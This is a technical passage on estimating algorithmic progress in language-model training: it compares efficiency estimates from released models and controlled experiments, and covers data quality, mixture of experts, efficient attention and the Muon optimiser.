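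Whitfill and colleagues also assume that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, so if growth in compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves. Under OpenAI's spending projections, this moves the date when AI can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. The assumption may overestimate the delay because it excludes improvements that human or AI researchers could find without more compute.

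### Catching up and moving the frontier

The highest estimates come from the fixed-performance approach. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores between 5 and 65, Scher drew a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any before. The median line implies an efficiency gain of 16× a year. An average weighted towards the scores with better data implies 57×, which the title rounds to 60×. Individual lines range from 2× to 30,000×.

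For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed for a given level of performance would fall 40-fold in a year. However, the newer model cost more to run on the tests because it reasoned at much greater length, and this higher cost per answer offsets some of the saving in training compute.

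Scher describes these figures as catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how much the most capable models improve through better recipes when compute stays the same. Catch-up can be faster because later developers know the capability is possible and may know how the first team achieved it. They can also use the first team's model to generate training data or, as with DistilBERT, to train a smaller imitation, which is called distillation. Studies usually count the smaller model's compute but not the larger model's.

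The difference matters for forecasts. Suppose the largest model took 10²⁵ operations to train, and distillation produces an equally capable model with 10²⁴. Catch-up progress is tenfold, but as Epoch AI points out, distillation from that model does not let anyone reach a higher capability with 10²⁵ operations. A forecaster who multiplied the compute of the next large run by ten would overestimate its performance. The catch-up rate is the right one for estimating how soon smaller companies could match an ability that only one laboratory has today.

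Missing information can push a catch-up estimate in either direction. Several leading developers do not disclose their training compute, so an inefficient model may appear to be the first to reach a score. For example, Scher had no good compute estimate for OpenAI's o1, so xAI's very large Grok 3 set the starting point instead. A starting point that is too high makes the later fall in compute look steeper, while missing data on efficient later models makes it look too shallow. Errors in known figures mostly raise the estimate, because the method selects the model with the least reported compute. An early version of the analysis gave 200× a year, before Scher corrected a few figures in Epoch AI's database.

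Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, first argued that the result was due to Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. Scher removed both, and the estimates became 16× and 44×. Shah accepted that he had been wrong about the two models, but still thought the method was too sensitive to choices that should not matter. He also agreed that 3× a year is too low for catch-up.

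Scher and Shah ended up with similar forecasts. Scher's overall estimate of the efficiency gain was 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. Scher predicted that within a year, a model trained with about one-twentieth of the compute of a September 2025 DeepSeek model would nearly match its score. Shah predicted about one-thirteenth. Both forecasts came due on 29 September 2026. Settling them requires a stable index, but Scher expected the index's mix of benchmarks to change.

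The fixed-performance method also gave a wide range in *Rosetta Stone*, from 2× to 400× a year with a median of about 10×. Ho and colleagues considered this less reliable than their main estimate. Scher fairly objected that the main estimate takes its slope from only 12 Llama models. But noise in that slope does not make the fixed-performance estimate a better measure of frontier progress.

### Post-training and training towards benchmarks

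Developers publish little about the compute they use in post-training, the further training after the main run. Estimates from pretraining loss leave out the benefits of post-training, so they are too low as a measure of overall progress. Estimates from benchmark scores include those benefits but usually count only the main run's compute, so they tend to be too high. Scher thinks the omitted compute is under 10% for most models, though much more for Grok 4. The omission may be growing. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes GPT-5's smaller training budget to OpenAI's decision to focus on post-training a smaller model.

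Epoch AI estimates the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10× on some science and mathematics tests, and the gain from other individual post-training techniques at usually 5× to 30×. Part of the gain from reasoning models comes from using extra compute on each answer, as in the comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b.

Training towards benchmarks can also raise the estimate, if newer models improve more on the tests than in ordinary use. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that major developers advertise with ones they do not. Models looked only 0.12 units more capable on the advertised benchmarks, equal to two or three months of progress, and the difference could have been due to chance. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison would not detect training towards the kinds of task that both groups contain.

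The table collects the estimates for language models. The intervals describe different kinds of uncertainty, so their widths are not directly comparable.

| Estimate | Measure of performance | Gain per year | Range | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts | 2.7× | 1.8–6.4× | 95% interval |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× | Three model families |
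| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizon | 3.5× | 2–40× | 95% interval as listed by Epoch AI |
| Scher, 2025 | Catch-up on a benchmark index | 16–57× | 2–200× | 80% interval around Scher's overall estimate of 20× |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Overall judgement | 10× | 2–50× | 80% interval |

The last row is a personal guess by Anson Ho, lead author of both Ho papers, in Epoch AI's February 2026 essay. Ho argues that several approaches are unlikely to all indicate rapid progress by coincidence. That is reasonable, but the 2025 estimates rely heavily on Epoch AI's training compute records, so they are less independent than they look. Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, which runs to mid-September 2026, includes no newer yearly estimate.

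Other evidence points to the lower part of the range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about 4× a year. It also cites a study of AI prices that estimated about 3× a year after limiting the comparison to open models and adjusting for cheaper hardware. That study concerns the cost of running models, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

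If efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's recipe would be about a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds this hard to explain by algorithms alone, because the two models have fairly similar designs. It attributes much of the gain to better data and scale-dependent improvements.

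## Experiments that separate architecture, training method and data

Developers usually change architecture, training method and data together, so released models rarely show which change produced a gain. Researchers can separate the causes by training small models that differ in only one respect. In two such studies, changes to the transformer and its training since about 2017 cut the compute needed by less than a factor of four. The switch from LSTMs to transformers and the improvement in data each saved more compute. It is much less certain that these results explain the rates of progress estimated from released models, because the results would have to hold for training runs many thousands of times larger.

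### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and put back older components one at a time. They trained each version on 20 tokens per parameter, tried at least three learning rates, and measured the compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. At that loss, a model typically gives the right token a probability of only 0.5%.

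The figures here come from the current version of the paper. Many posts still quote the November 2025 version, in which the estimate of total progress was 6,930× instead of 3,360×.

| Change | What the component does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GeLU to SwiGLU | Applies a non-linear step inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Sinusoidal to rotary encoding | Tells the network where each token stands | 1.44× |
| Normalisation after attention to normalisation before it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87× |
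| Layer normalisation to RMSNorm | Does the same with a simpler calculation | 1.09× |
| Older learning-rate schedules to cosine decay | Lowers the step size during training | under 1.05× |
| SGD to AdamW | Turns errors into parameter changes | 1.67× |

The last gain, from replacing SGD with AdamW, depends heavily on tuning. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is an older optimiser that uses the same step size for every parameter. It did very badly with batches of more than 128 passages. Gundlach and colleagues narrowed the gap between the two optimisers to 1.67× by using batches of 64 and other settings recommended in a 2025 paper. Without that paper, they would have credited AdamW with a much larger improvement.

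They also found that the paper introducing a component usually reports a larger gain than later papers that use the component as a baseline. A forecaster who collects gains from the original papers will therefore tend to overestimate progress.

### Gains that combine to less than their product

Efficiency gains from separate improvements can combine to less than their product, although forecasters often assume that they multiply. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with a 2017-style one that combined the older activation function, position encoding, normalisation and learning-rate schedule. The separate gains from updating these components multiply to 3.55×, but the modern transformer was only 1.33× as efficient as the old one. When they started from an LSTM instead, the product was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. Both products are too high by a factor of about 2.7,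 so nearly all of the overestimate comes from the later changes to the transformer.

An ablation can overstate a component's contribution because the rest of the network suits it. Suppose two components are useful only together, and jointly they halve the compute needed. Removing either one loses the whole twofold gain, so multiplying the results of two separate ablations gives a fourfold total. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might then run worse than the original Model T. Adding components one at a time to an old recipe can instead understate their contributions, since neither component in this example would help by itself.

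The size of the discrepancy is less certain than its direction. The 1.33× figure comes from curves fitted to models of several sizes. The gain from the four changes is 2.7× when estimated from individual training curves, which makes the product only about 30% too high.

### LSTMs compared with transformers

The ablations measured each gain at a single level of loss. To find out how the gains change with compute, Gundlach and colleagues trained two series of transformers, one modern and one 2017-style, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and a series of LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. They trained every model on 40 tokens per parameter so that no run stopped before its most efficient point. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results of each architecture.

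A modern transformer reached a loss of 5.3 with about 10¹⁵ operations, while an LSTM needed 7.9 times as many, which is the combined gain reported above. To reach a lower loss, the LSTM needed 29 times as many operations as the modern transformer. The fitted exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for the modern one, so the original transformer already had most of the increase in slope.

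A poorly tuned LSTM could produce the same pattern, so the tuning matters. For each architecture, the researchers tested eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes in short runs, and used the results to set the rate for the full runs. They also tried a two-layer LSTM, which did worse than a single-layer one at every size. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, was standard in earlier LSTM training, but they left it out because it raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5.

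Better settings for the LSTM could still narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published research on how LSTMs scale, whereas the field took years to learn how to scale transformers well. But the experiment's short passages, of only 128 tokens, probably favour the LSTM, because Kaplan and colleagues had found that transformers gain their advantage on tokens later in a passage.

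### The extrapolation to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their estimate of a frontier training budget in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | Extended from small models |
| Correcting the split between parameters and tokens | 3.7× | Calculated from Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula |
| Other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | Ablations and other papers |
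| Total | 3,360× | Product of the three |

On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the total. The 352× gain is for a transformer that follows Kaplan and colleagues' inefficient rule for dividing compute. With the better rule, the advantage over an LSTM is the product of the first two rows, about 1,300×. The split of this advantage between the architecture and the rule therefore depends partly on the accounting method.

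The extrapolation reaches far beyond the models in the experiment. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train and the largest LSTM about 10¹⁷. Extending the transformer's curve to 1.3 × 10²² operations adds nearly five orders of magnitude. To match a transformer trained with that much compute, an LSTM would need 200 million times the compute of the largest LSTM in the experiment, or about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

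The range of 485× to 35,860× quoted earlier for the total assumes that the loss at 10¹⁶ operations stays fixed. If the coefficient of the power law stays fixed instead, changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter gives a range of 17× to 2.16 million×. The narrower range is fairer because it keeps the curves close to the measured losses, but its upper end is still 74 times its lower end.

The gain that Gundlach and colleagues treat as constant could also grow with compute. They consider the difference between 0.089 and 0.093 negligible, and it is negligible within their experiments. If it were real and persisted, the modern transformer's advantage over the 2017-style one would roughly double between 10¹⁵ and 10²² operations.

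### Old recipes with new data

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same data. In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment that varied the data as well. They chose one openly published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models from combinations of the two, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets range from OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's training text, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection of web pages.

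Patel and Han compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. They could not use loss, because a model does better on test text that resembles its training data. They calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to match the score of an older one. At 10¹⁹ operations, the gain from 2019 to 2025 was 12.0× for data and 3.7× for model recipes. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

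Here "recipe" excludes both the data and the split between parameters and tokens. Patel and Han searched for the best model size for each combination and budget, so even the 2019 recipe benefited from Hoffmann and colleagues' correction. They also used the same tokeniser and passage length throughout. Their 3.7× therefore covers architecture, the optimiser and training settings, but not every improvement developers made to their models in those years.

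The data gain mostly reflects quality. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ operations would train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText, the oldest dataset, was large enough for this, with about 9 billion tokens. A larger run would have had to repeat it many times, and newer datasets would then also have had the advantage of size.

Which data is better also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han were not surprised, because their benchmarks use ordinary English prose and much of the Pile is unlike it. Models trained on the Pile might do better on a test of programming or patent law.

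### Why the joint gain is 15× and not 44×

Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 data directly with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data and found a joint gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. The separate gains were 1.51× a year for data (12.0× over six years) and 1.24× a year for recipes (3.7×). Multiplying them gives 1.87× a year, or 44× over six years, which overestimates the total gain about threefold.

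This may seem to conflict with another of their results. They trained models with every pairing of the seven recipes and seven datasets, using 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations for each pairing. Adding a fixed number of points for the recipe to a fixed number for the dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. If every tenfold increase in compute also raised scores by the same number of points, whatever the recipe and data, adding points would be equivalent to multiplying gains, and the joint gain would be 44×.

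The gains multiply only if the curves are straight and parallel. Suppose the score rises by 10 points per tenfold increase in compute for a model with either the new data or the new recipe. A 12.0× gain is then worth 10.8 points and a 3.7× gain is worth 5.7, so a model with both improvements scores 16.5 points higher. If that model's score rises by 14 points per tenfold increase, each point represents less compute, and the model can match the old score with only 15 times less compute, rather than the 44 times less that multiplying the gains would give.

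These slopes are hypothetical, and Patel and Han do not show that steeper curves are the cause. The newest pair may also have scored below the sum, since 12% of the variation is unexplained and each pairing was trained only once. Whatever the cause, a forecast should use the joint rate, because developers adopt new recipes and new data together.

### The case that most progress is data progress

The result supports Beren Millidge's claim that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better data. In his view, few changes to learning algorithms had made a large difference in recent years, apart from reinforcement learning and training stages added between pretraining and post-training. Both also depend on suitable data.

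His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to data. Qwen3 was trained on more text, and much more of it resembled the tasks used to evaluate models, including synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Training on more text also takes more compute, which must account for part of the improvement, so this comparison alone cannot show how much compute better data saves.

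Millidge also cites the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, which he puts at around $1 billion each. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including simulated environments in which models practise tasks. Companies would not pay this much if they thought the data did little to improve their models. But this spending doesn't show how much compute the data saves, and some of it may pay for abilities that models could not learn from any amount of ordinary web text.

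Millidge presented his case as a judgement from experience, without detailed evidence, and suggested testing it by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han ran nearly this experiment and found that the data made the larger difference, as he had predicted.

It can be hard to separate the effects of data from those of training method, even when the models are well documented. In a discussion of Byrnes's essay, a reader pointed out that Gopher, from 2021, matches the HellaSwag scores of two open model families from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute. The reader could find no algorithm in the Gopher paper that would explain this. Byrnes replied that DeepMind had trained Gopher on about 20 times as much text from books. Better data or DeepMind's unpublished skill at training could explain the difference, and comparing finished models cannot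 separate the two explanations.

The distinction matters to forecasters because data might improve at a different rate from algorithms. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han used are selections from the same crawl of the web, and better selection can only help so much. Millidge became slightly more pessimistic about fast progress, because models that need experts to cover each skill in detail seem to lack a general ability to learn. One reply was that companies can keep identifying missing skills and building training data for them until AI can do most jobs, and that AI systems increasingly help with this work. The disagreement is mainly about cost and how well models transfer what they learn to skills they weren't trained on, and neither experiment measures these.

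### Small models and filtered data

Patel and Han doubt that data would matter as much in larger models. A small model has little capacity, so it does better when developers train it on only the most useful text. A large model can learn from mediocre text too. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large training run would have to repeat it many times, which usually works less well than training once on a larger, more varied collection. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper Forethought cites, found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all.

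Other evidence suggests that good data remains an advantage at larger compute budgets. A study of historical web datasets, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, used between 10²⁰ and 10²² operations, up to 1,000 times Patel and Han's largest budget. Most of the older datasets were within a factor of three of one another, but the researchers claimed a tenfold gain for their own filtered dataset. That figure may be high for the same reason as other gains reported by inventors.

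Filtering is only one way to improve data. Patel and Han did not test synthetic text, material written by experts or new sources. Filtering could become less important in large models while these other methods became more important.

### Improvements that make larger runs possible

Compute-equivalent gain can understate the value of better architecture. Patel and Han think better architecture and training methods helped mainly by making it possible for developers to use more compute. As models and clusters of chips grow, training can become unstable, or the network may need more memory than the chips have. Better normalisation and starting values keep training stable, and more efficient forms of attention save memory. Small models rarely have these problems, so experiments on them show little or no benefit from the solutions.

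Gundlach and colleagues also note that RMSNorm and newer learning-rate schedules saved little compute in their ablations but make training more reliable. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives long passages as another example. The original transformer could in principle handle passages of any length, but once they were longer than fairly short, its memory demands left the chips almost idle. Later forms of attention removed much of that limit. Byrnes considers them very important but found no good way to express their value as compute saved.

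This is a good argument that architecture matters more than the 3.7× figure suggests, but it is not a reason to raise the efficiency rate in a forecast. If better normalisation lets a laboratory train with ten times as much compute, the forecaster already counts that increase as growth in compute. The argument matters more for forecasting compute itself, which can keep growing only if researchers keep solving such problems.

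### Limited tuning and missing components

Both experiments are small because they had to be cheap. Gundlach and colleagues did their final runs in three days on eight V100 GPUs, a chip from 2017. Training GPT-3 took about 30,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest run.

Tuning is a problem for both. The best settings differ between recipes, and a badly tuned old recipe makes a new one look better. Patel and Han adjusted mainly the peak learning rate. For OLMo 2 they used the values that its developers recommend for models of this size, while for the older recipes they fitted values from a limited search. This may have favoured the newest recipe, so the 3.7× could be too high. They warn that the true uncertainty about recipes is larger than their error bars. The recipe of the open model GPT-NeoX did better than GPT-2's at every budget below 10¹⁹ operations but worse at 10¹⁹,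 which may only be noise in the benchmarks.

Published recipes might also understate what better methods can do at this scale. In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants cut the operations needed to train a model of similar size almost 30-fold with the data held fixed. They tuned everything for one small run, whereas the designers of OLMo 2 wanted a recipe for much larger models. The estimated gain, 3.7× or nearly 30×, therefore depends heavily on which recipe represents a given year.

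Gundlach and colleagues tested only a few of the components in modern models. A critic put the number of innovations in the field at more than 40 and listed about 15 that the team had not tested, taken from models released after the study period ended in 2023. But even within that period, the team relied on other papers for mixture of experts, tokenisers and data. Byrnes tried to allow for the missing items by judgement. He guesses that, apart from the transformer itself and the correction to how developers divide compute, all improvements to learning algorithms since 2018 come to less than 10×, or about 30% a year. That is slightly faster than Patel and Han's 24% a year for recipes.

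### How much of the observed progress this explains

Ho and colleagues estimated from released models that better methods had cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues can account for only 75.8× at the small scale of their ablations, which leaves a gap of 290×. They get 75.8× by multiplying their measured 7.9× by 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for data and 1.6 for tokenisers. The product may be too high, since their own ablations show that such products tend to overstate the total gain. Byrnes also doubts the tokeniser figure. He thinks it comes from comparing good practice with using a tokeniser built for English on several languages, a mistake developers would not normally make.

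At 2023 compute, the experiments' total of 3,360× covers the eleven years from 2012, while Ho and colleagues' 22,000× covers only the nine years from 2014, so the 6.5-fold gap between them understates the difference. The yearly rates are easier to compare. They are about 2.1× from the experiments and 2.83× from released models, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 28 over eleven years. Including the same factors for data and tokenisers would raise the experiments' total to about 16,000×, which would still leave a gap of almost sixfold over that period.

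The uncertainty on both sides is much larger than a factor of six, so the experiments are compatible with Ho and colleagues' estimate but don't confirm it. Some readers found the original agreement suspiciously good. Byrnes notes that a full accounting should attribute some of the gain to innovations the experiments omit, including those for handling long passages. Fogelson, a co-author of the study, replied in an online discussion that the results would matter even if the total were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, because much of the measured gain would still require scale and the measure would still behave strangely when gains depend on scale. He also denied that the study shows data must account for the remaining gain.

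Better data explains progress on benchmarks more naturally than it explains lower loss on a fixed text. Practice questions help a model answer questions but do little to help it predict a Wikipedia article. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate uses loss, so Millidge's argument applies less to it than to later estimates based on benchmarks. But when Ho and colleagues tried to break down the gain they had measured, most of it seemed to come from needing fewer tokens, as one would expect if the data had improved. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

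Patel and Han's joint rate of 1.57× a year leaves a larger gap. At that rate, efficiency improves 15-fold in six years, compared with 729-fold at 3× a year. Their experiment omits the corrected split between parameters and tokens, mixture of experts, better tokenisers, longer passages and any gain that appears only in larger models, all of which would raise the total. If the first two each doubled efficiency and their gains multiplied fully, the total would be 60×, still only about a twelfth of 729×.

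Neither experiment covers post-training, which contributes to estimates based on benchmark scores, such as Ho and colleagues' 6× a year. Distillation and synthetic data could explain some of the remaining progress. Epoch AI is not fully convinced, because some of the observational studies tried to exclude models trained with either and still found very fast progress.

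## Whether small-scale gains survive in large training runs

The experiments that isolate one change at a time used models far smaller than commercial ones, and an improvement found at that size can grow, shrink or disappear in a larger run. Of the changes developers have recently adopted, mixture of experts has the best evidence of a gain that grows with compute. The Chinese company Moonshot reported that an optimiser called Muon roughly halves the compute needed for training, but a more careful comparison found a much smaller gain that shrank as models grew. New forms of attention mostly make finished models cheaper to run.

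An improvement moves the scaling curve directly only if it reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss. Making a model cheaper to run or extending its context does not move the curve, although developers can use the savings from cheaper running for longer reasoning. More stable training can make a larger run possible, but forecasters already count that as growth in compute. Most published figures come from the companies that built the models, so the few comparisons by outsiders deserve extra weight.

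### Mixture of experts

Recent mixture-of-experts models are fine-grained, meaning that their layers have many small sub-networks, called experts, instead of a few large ones. This lets the router select from more combinations of experts. Ling-mini-beta, a pilot model from the Chinese company Ant Group, has 384 experts in a layer and uses 12 of them for each token, plus one that is always on.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments behind this design. The Ant Group team trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and measured how much more compute a dense model needed to reach the same loss as a mixture-of-experts model. They fitted separate rules for the learning rate and batch size of each type of model. Separate rules matter because each expert sees only part of a batch, so mixture-of-experts models do best with larger batches.

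With compute per token held constant, the loss fell every time the team added more experts to choose from, down to designs that use only 0.8% of their experts at once. Making the experts smaller helped up to a point and then did harm. The gain over dense models rose with compute for every design they tested. Their fitted formula is

$$\text{gain} = \hat{A}^{\,a + d\log C + \beta \log G + \gamma(\log G)^2}$$

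where $\hat{A}$ is the share of experts in use, adjusted for diminishing returns, $G$ measures how finely the layer is divided, and $C$ is training compute. The coefficient $d$ is −0.076. Because $\hat{A}$ is less than 1, a more negative exponent means a larger gain.

For a design that uses 3.1% of its experts, with $G = 12$, the formula gives a gain of 2.9 at 10¹⁸ operations, 4.6 at 10²⁰ and 7.2 at 10²², rising by about 26% with each tenfold increase in compute. These figures use logarithms to base 10 for compute and base 2 for $G$, which reproduces the team's own prediction. At the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, the formula would give about 16, but that much compute is far beyond anything the team tested.

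The team did test its prediction for 10²² operations. Ling-mini-beta has 17.5 billion parameters but uses only 0.85 billion per token. The team trained it and a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens, using about 5 × 10²¹ operations for Ling-mini-beta and 3.7 × 10²² for the dense model. Even the smaller budget was 17 times the largest one in the experiments on model design. The final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks against the dense model's 44.0. Results on individual benchmarks varied widely. Ling-mini-beta scored 51.8 against 35.4 on one programming test, but 35.7 against 48.0 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

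This is good evidence that the gain survives at a moderately large scale, though the exact figure of 7 is less certain. Under the refitted loss formula used earlier for GPT-3, a loss difference of 0.01 would correspond to about 20% of the compute. Both models also trained far past the compute-optimal point, on about 160 tokens per parameter for the dense model and 1,200 per active parameter for Ling-mini-beta. The comparison therefore shows how much compute mixture of experts saves in heavily trained models, which may differ from the saving when both types are trained compute-optimally.

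Clark and colleagues found in 2022 that the advantage of mixture of experts faded as models grew. Tian and colleagues attribute this to training every model on the same amount of text. They estimate from their fits that, for a training run of 10²² operations, the best mixture-of-experts model uses 44% less compute per token than the best dense model and trains on 1.8 times as many tokens. A fixed dataset would therefore leave large mixture-of-experts models undertrained. An improvement can appear to fade with scale because researchers tested it with settings that suited the older method.

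Poor training settings can also inflate a gain. Tian and colleagues usually found gains of less than tenfold in the range they tested. They think the study that reported a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ operations got a larger figure partly because it used the same training settings at every budget, and partly because its design used a smaller share of its experts.

These results suggest that the constant twofold gain in Gundlach and colleagues' accounting is too low. Under the Ant Group formula, if the compute used for a series of mixture-of-experts models grew 4.1-fold a year, their advantage over dense transformers would grow about 15% a year instead of staying constant. A forecaster should add this growth only to a curve for dense models. The savings in time and money are smaller than the savings in operations, because chips must hold all 17.5 billion parameters and pass tokens between experts,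 which the study does not count.

The largest comparison is less controlled. Josephson notes that DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1. DeepSeek-V3 combined mixture of experts with a more compact form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic. The combination worked in a very large run, but the two models were also trained on different data, so the elevenfold difference does not measure the effect of any one component.

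### Attention that costs less to run

In each attention layer, a transformer stores a key and a value for every earlier token and compares each new token with all the stored keys. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text, and the total number of comparisons grows with the square of that length. Long documents and long chains of reasoning therefore take a lot of memory and computation.

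*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two ways to reduce the number of cache entries that attention reads. Compressed sparse attention merges the entries of neighbouring tokens and reads only the most relevant merged entries. Heavily compressed attention merges many more tokens into each entry but reads all the entries. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), the smaller model in the series, V4-Flash, has 21 layers that each select 512 entries and 20 layers that read a cache compressed 128 to 1. For a text of a million tokens, each of those 20 layers reads about 7,800 entries instead of a million.

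DeepSeek reports that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro uses 27% as many operations per generated token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much cache. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%. These savings are in inference, so forecasters cannot count them as compute-equivalent gains. At the context lengths ordinarily used in training, the possible saving is much smaller. Tian and colleagues found that their models did best with 30–40% of their operations in attention, so even eliminating all attention compute would cut training compute by at most a factor of 1.7.

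DeepSeek also reports that V4-Flash, before any post-training, beat V3.2 on most of the company's internal tests despite having fewer parameters. This suggests that the new recipe is better overall, but it does not isolate the effect of attention, because DeepSeek also changed the optimiser and the connections between layers. The next model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), uses a newer version of compressed sparse attention in 38 of its 40 layers. DeepSeek again emphasises the lower cost of deployment.

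### Hybrid linear attention

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size memory, but it works badly for language models by itself. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, concluded in *MiniMax-01* (2025) that purely linear models cannot reliably retrieve information from earlier in a text. In the company's tests, a hybrid with some ordinary attention layers matched or beat a standard transformer at retrieval.

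Moonshot developed a more selective version called Kimi Delta Attention. For each new token, it looks up the value the memory already holds for that token's key and writes in only the difference between that and the new value. Older information decays at a separate rate for each row of the memory. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) combined it with full attention in a model that has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. According to the summary in Frankenstein Transformer's software documentation, *KDA Attention*, they found that the model scored better than full attention on every task they evaluated, used up to 75% less cache and generated text up to six times faster with a million tokens of context. The cache figure is what one would expect if three in four layers no longer have a growing cache.

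There is some evidence that hybrids also reduce training compute. *Every Attention Matters* (2025), the report on the Ring-linear models, fitted scaling curves to hybrid and standard designs and found that the hybrids had consistently lower loss for the same compute. Designs with seven linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer did well at high compute budgets, so the gain did not fade within the range tested. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and left open whether its findings hold beyond 10 billion.

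A newer comparison comes closer to that size. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet, an older linear layer, with Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points. These are again the developer's own figures. If the loss was near 2, a drop of 0.02 would match the gain from about 1.2 times the compute on Kaplan and colleagues' line, but from about twice the compute on the later formula with an irreducible floor. It is hard to know which conversion is closer without a full scaling curve for both designs.

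Hybrids of linear and full attention work in very large models. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) covers Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, whose 397-billion-parameter model uses full attention in only 15 of its 60 layers. A company might choose this design just because it is cheaper to run, so its adoption is weak evidence that it saves training compute.

### Muon

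Muon treats the parameters of a layer as a matrix and adjusts the whole update at once, whereas AdamW adjusts each parameter separately. Any update matrix can be written as $M = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ contain directions and $\Sigma$ gives the strength of each. Muon replaces it with

$$O = UV^{\top}$$

so every direction gets the same strength and a few dominant ones cannot take over. Computing this exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication.

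In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot (2025) reported that their modified version of Muon needs only about 52% of the training operations that AdamW needs, a 1.9-fold gain in efficiency. The original version had done well in small models, but its advantage shrank when they trained larger models on more text, because some parameters grew beyond the range in which the chips' number format is precise. They fixed this by adding weight decay, which steadily pulls parameters back towards zero. They also rescaled the updates so that matrices of different shapes changed at similar rates. They then used the modified version to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens.

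Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many of the speedups claimed for new optimisers rested on badly tuned baselines. Starting from the GPT-3 recipe for a model of about 100 million parameters, they made AdamW up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate, a gain as large as many papers claim for a new optimiser.

They then compared AdamW with ten other optimisers in models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. In six small set-ups, they tuned each optimiser one setting at a time until no further change noticeably improved the loss. They used those results to find which settings needed retuning at larger sizes, and extrapolated the best values to 1.2 billion parameters. A full search for AdamW at that size improved the loss by less than 0.003, so the extrapolated settings were nearly as good as directly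 tuned ones.

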